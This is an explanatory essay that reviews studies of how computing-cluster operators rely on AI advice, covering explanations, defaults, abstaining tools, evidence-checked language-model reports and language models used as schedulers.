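In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when using them to check the AI's answer took much less effort than solving the maze alone. If an answer is hard to check, people tend to accept it without checking.

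On a cluster, "a 400-node job holds the machine until 22:00" is a better reason to give with advice than "historical patterns indicate congestion", because it names something specific that the operator can confirm with one command.

Steyvers and colleagues found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025) that longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers but no better at telling which were right.

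In the quiz tournaments, evidence appeared to be the useful part of an explanation. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when the AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question. The researchers also compared how well 57 features of the explanations predicted correct answers and the answers people chose. A language model's rating of how well the explanation showed understanding of the question predicted correctness 76% of the time. More superficial features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations, predicted people's choices 70% of the time. Only the use of evidence was among the six best predictors of both correctness and people's choices.

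These are correlations, since nobody varied the explanations at random. The better AI systems may have both cited more clues and given better answers. When teams decided to revise their answers, they cited agreement between the AI systems in 54.8% of cases and explanations in only 4.4%.

### Reasons that depend on the model

A reason given for a forecast can be easy to check and still lead an operator to the wrong action. *Towards a Consistent Interpretation of AIOps Models* (Lyu, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem in AIOps, the use of machine learning to run computer systems. It describes a hypothetical engineer whose model predicts job failures and ranks a competing job from another team among the main factors. The engineer considers asking that team to reschedule its job. But another model, which needs less computation and was trained on the same data, doesn't treat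 the competing job as important.

To see how often models disagree in this way, Lyu and colleagues used 28 days of records from a Google cluster. For each day except the last, they trained 70 models to predict job failures, using seven methods ten times each. For each model, they shuffled the values of one feature at a time and ranked the features by how much worse the predictions became.

Agreement between the rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was typically 0.81 among the most accurate models and between 0.47 and 0.53 in the three less accurate groups. It became strong once models reached an AUC of about 0.75. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen job that fails than to a randomly chosen job that succeeds, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A tool whose model has an AUC below 0.75 should probably not offer reasons of this kind.

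Even if every accurate model ranked the competing job highly, that wouldn't prove the job causes failures. It might start at the same time as a nightly backup that does. Lyu and colleagues also found that a model gave the same ranking every time if they fixed all the random choices in its training, but this consistency doesn't make a reason more likely to be true.

The tool should say "failures are more common while job X is running" rather than "job X causes failures", because the records show only an association. Before asking for a permanent change, the engineer could have the other team move its job on some randomly chosen nights and compare the number of failures on those nights with the number on other nights.

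### What happens when nobody chooses

Advice comes with a default even if nobody planned one. If "move jobs" is already ticked in a panel, an operator who clicks through without reading accepts the advice. If a request for approval expires after an hour, an operator who is away from the screen rejects it.

Cluster users often leave such presets alone. Many keep the default time limit for their jobs, and most service owners at Adobe left the processor slider at its preset value. Neither case shows what would have happened with a different preset.

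The quiz tournaments provide some evidence from a setting where people could see the consequences. In another part of each game, AI teammates could answer questions on their own unless a team muted them. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have with their AI teammates on throughout. But 73% of the decisions to mute came later than they would have with perfect foresight. The default may have caused some of this delay, but teams also needed time to see an AI fail. *AI, Take the Wheel* didn't test the opposite default, with the AI off until a team switched it on.

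Designers can choose a default by asking which option gives the better result for someone who doesn't read the advice. Suppose a right-sizing tool recommends a smaller allocation and is right 90% of the time. A correct change saves $100, and a wrong one slows the service and costs $2,000. Accepting without reading then changes the owner's position by

0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $2,000 = −$110

on average, so the panel should preselect the current allocation. If the owner can undo a bad change within minutes and limit the damage to $200, the same click gains $70 on average, and the smaller allocation is the better default.

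Preselecting an option also makes it harder to tell from the records how much operators rely on the advice. A 95% acceptance rate may mean that operators agree with the advice or that they accept whatever the panel has preselected. The log should therefore record which option was preselected, and a center could vary the default at random for decisions where a mistake does little harm.

### When a tool should withhold advice

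A tool should abstain when it has no good basis for advice. *OmniPilot* (Balamurugan and Bush, 2026) describes how a tool can detect such cases. The OmniPilot tool advises people who want to run a language model on a shared cluster at Harvard University. It predicts the speed, power use and memory use of each option, then recommends the type and number of GPUs and the numerical precision.

OmniPilot gives 80% prediction intervals and uses past errors to adjust their width. Those errors provide little information about conditions absent from the tool's data, so it also records the range of its training data on each of seven measures. If a request falls outside any of these ranges, the tool reports "low" confidence, however narrow the interval is.

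Balamurugan and Bush tested five cases outside the training range, including a new family of language models, longer texts and more simultaneous requests. The predictions were off by 24% to 46%, and none of the five prediction intervals contained the measured speed. In one case, the interval ran from 6,545 to 17,873 tokens (pieces of words) per second, but the measured speed was 24,353.

The range check flagged all five cases, which the researchers had chosen from outside the range. This confirms that the check works as designed but doesn't show what share of bad predictions it would catch in normal use.

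A confidence label can still mislead on more ordinary requests. The researchers found this in predictions for workloads they had held out of training.

| Stated confidence | Predictions | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| High | 201 | 18% |
| Medium | 52 | 146% |
| Low | 8 | 39% |

Errors were much larger for predictions labelled "medium" than for those labelled "low", although a few extreme misses may account for much of the difference. The average error over all 261 predictions is about 44%, and leaving out the eight labelled "low" doesn't change that. Leaving out the "medium" ones as well would cut the average to 18%, but 23% of requests would then get no advice. Operators should therefore ask both how often a tool abstains and how large its errors are when it makes a prediction.

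Operators also need a fallback when the tool abstains. OmniPilot switches to fixed rules, which Balamurugan and Bush did not evaluate, but a simple rule may be enough. In tests on 66 workloads, the cheapest hardware that could run the model was the best option 91% of the time, while OmniPilot picked the best option 92% of the time. "Best" meant the highest score on a formula that the researchers had tuned to one expert operator's preferences. The tool could also suggest a next step, such as "No past runs with texts this long. Run a ten-minute test first."

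### Reports written by language models

A language model can explain a forecast fluently without evidence. *REPORT-OPS* (Konate, Akewar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to prevent such unsupported explanations at NERSC, a US national computing center. A language model plans what to look up and drafts the report, while a separate program checks each claim against rules the researchers wrote.

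Suppose a manager asks why a supercomputer was less busy last month. A short queue would fit the explanation that demand fell, while a long queue would contradict it. An outage counts as evidence only if it affected that machine that month. If its search of the incident records fails, the program marks the evidence about outages as unavailable, because a failed search doesn't show that no outage occurred.

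The system can then answer, answer with a stated limitation, or block the claim. One test question was which username was behind a faulty program that had contributed to an outage. The records included the type of program but no username, so the correct response was to block the claim.

Konate and colleagues tested three language models on 68 questions. Adding checks raised the share of claims with valid support from 41% to 90%, but 77% of the cases that needed a caveat or a refusal still received an unqualified answer.

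Both results can be true because a report can be accurate and still omit something essential. For example, it might correctly state that the machine was less busy in March and that an outage occurred on March 12, but omit that nobody had checked the queue. A reader would probably conclude that the outage caused the drop in activity. Operators therefore can't assume that the evidence is complete just because a report has no caveat. Listing each source beside the answer as found, missing or unavailable would help.

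The test is also limited evidence of usefulness. Two other language models graded the reports, and no outside operators took part. The researchers drew the questions, the reference answers and the system's rules from the same center's records, so the system may do worse elsewhere. Even at that center, the full system was right only 56% of the time on 13 questions that asked it to explain causes.

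### Language models as schedulers

Language models can also propose the schedule itself. Sharma and Kunkel (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Workload Mapping and Scheduling*, asked 21 models to assign four tasks to three machines so that the work finished as early as possible. Some tasks had to wait for others, and moving data between machines took time. Three models found the best schedule, which takes 9 hours and 20 seconds.

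Sharma and Kunkel count twelve more models as nearly optimal, but this means little because, by their calculations, even the slowest assignment they considered takes only a minute longer than the best one. Three of the twelve also gave finishing times shorter than the minimum possible, which a simple automatic check would have caught.

Their ratings also show that a clear explanation can accompany a faulty proposal. They rated the explanations of 18 models as clear, but 11 of those models broke at least one constraint. The three models with unclear explanations kept every constraint. An operator who approved the clearest proposals would have done badly on this problem, though one problem is too little to establish a general pattern.

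A separate program can catch many such errors. In *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM-Based Reasoning for Multiobjective HPC Job Scheduling*, Jadhav, Deelman and colleagues (2025) had two language models, o4-mini and Claude 3.7, schedule jobs on a simulated cluster of 256 nodes. At each step, the model wrote out its reasoning and chose an action, such as starting a job. The simulator rejected any action that needed more nodes or memory than were free and returned the reason to the model.

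The resulting schedules balanced short waits, fairness between users and full use of the machine. They often did better than running jobs strictly in order of arrival, but that is a weak standard because many clusters already use backfilling. Scheduling was also slow, taking about 12 minutes for 100 jobs with Claude 3.7 and more than an hour with o4-mini.

Today's models are much stronger than the ones in these tests, so the error rates and delays are mainly of historical interest. But even perfect scores wouldn't show that operators know when to rely on the schedules, because no operator in the tests had to decide whether to accept one.

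A study of reliance would show operators good and flawed schedules and record which ones they approve. It would need to add flawed schedules deliberately, because a model that is usually right makes few mistakes for operators to notice. Some schedules should have flaws that a simulator can't detect, such as a job that is validly scheduled but starts too late for a demonstration.

### Objections from engineers

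Some people who would receive this advice doubt it will help them. Majors and Hebert (2025) set out their objections in *AIOps*, presented at SREcon, a conference for site reliability engineers. Both worked at Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, so they had a commercial interest in the subject as well as experience of it.

Majors and Hebert's first objection is that a person who only supervises while a tool acts becomes complacent and loses touch with the system. On the blog My bad opinions, Hebert adds that people who take over only when automation reaches its limits generally need more training, not less. Majors and Hebert prefer tools that help people investigate. By that standard, a forecast shown with its evidence is better than an instruction alone.

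Google's engineers, by contrast, oppose preserving manual skills artificially. Majors and Hebert concede that not every company has excellent engineers and that "something can be better than nothing". Both sides may be right about different decisions. A center can automate thousands of small allocation changes and still have its staff make the few large ones so that they stay in practice.

Majors and Hebert also ask who is accountable when advice turns out badly. They suggest finding out who learns from the failure, who fixes it and who decides that an incident is under way. If a tool wrongly advises moving jobs and a research group misses its deadline, the operator has to explain why, so they have good reason to insist on seeing the forecast and the assumed costs.

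Other engineers complain about wasted time and vague promises. In *Human Factors in the Age of AI Ops*, Redick (2026) recalls many outages in which teams lost minutes chasing false positives, though this is one engineer's experience, not a measurement. Lex Neva, whose post for Honeycomb gave the 2025 talk its title, wants tools that make engineers' lives easier but found that most articles about them lacked detail.

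A year after the talk, one of the speakers, Majors (2026), had changed her mind. In *My (hypothetical) SRECon26 keynote*, she writes that skepticism "was reasonable for a time, and then it was not", and urges engineers to adopt AI early and build the safeguards for it. But her main reason is that AI has become much better at writing software, and she doesn't return to the questions of complacency and accountability.

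The 2025 talk also suggested tests that a buyer can run without first settling the argument. One is to define what would count as failure, then try the tool on old incidents. This test is fair only if the buyer gives the tool just the information available at the time, not the report written afterwards. Majors and Hebert also suggest asking staff to list their workarounds for the tool, which can reveal advice that people have learned to ignore.

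Another test is to turn the tool off for everyone for a week and see whether the team can still understand and manage the system. A quiet week may reveal little, so a center could run a practice incident that week and a similar one with the tool on, then compare how the team handles them.
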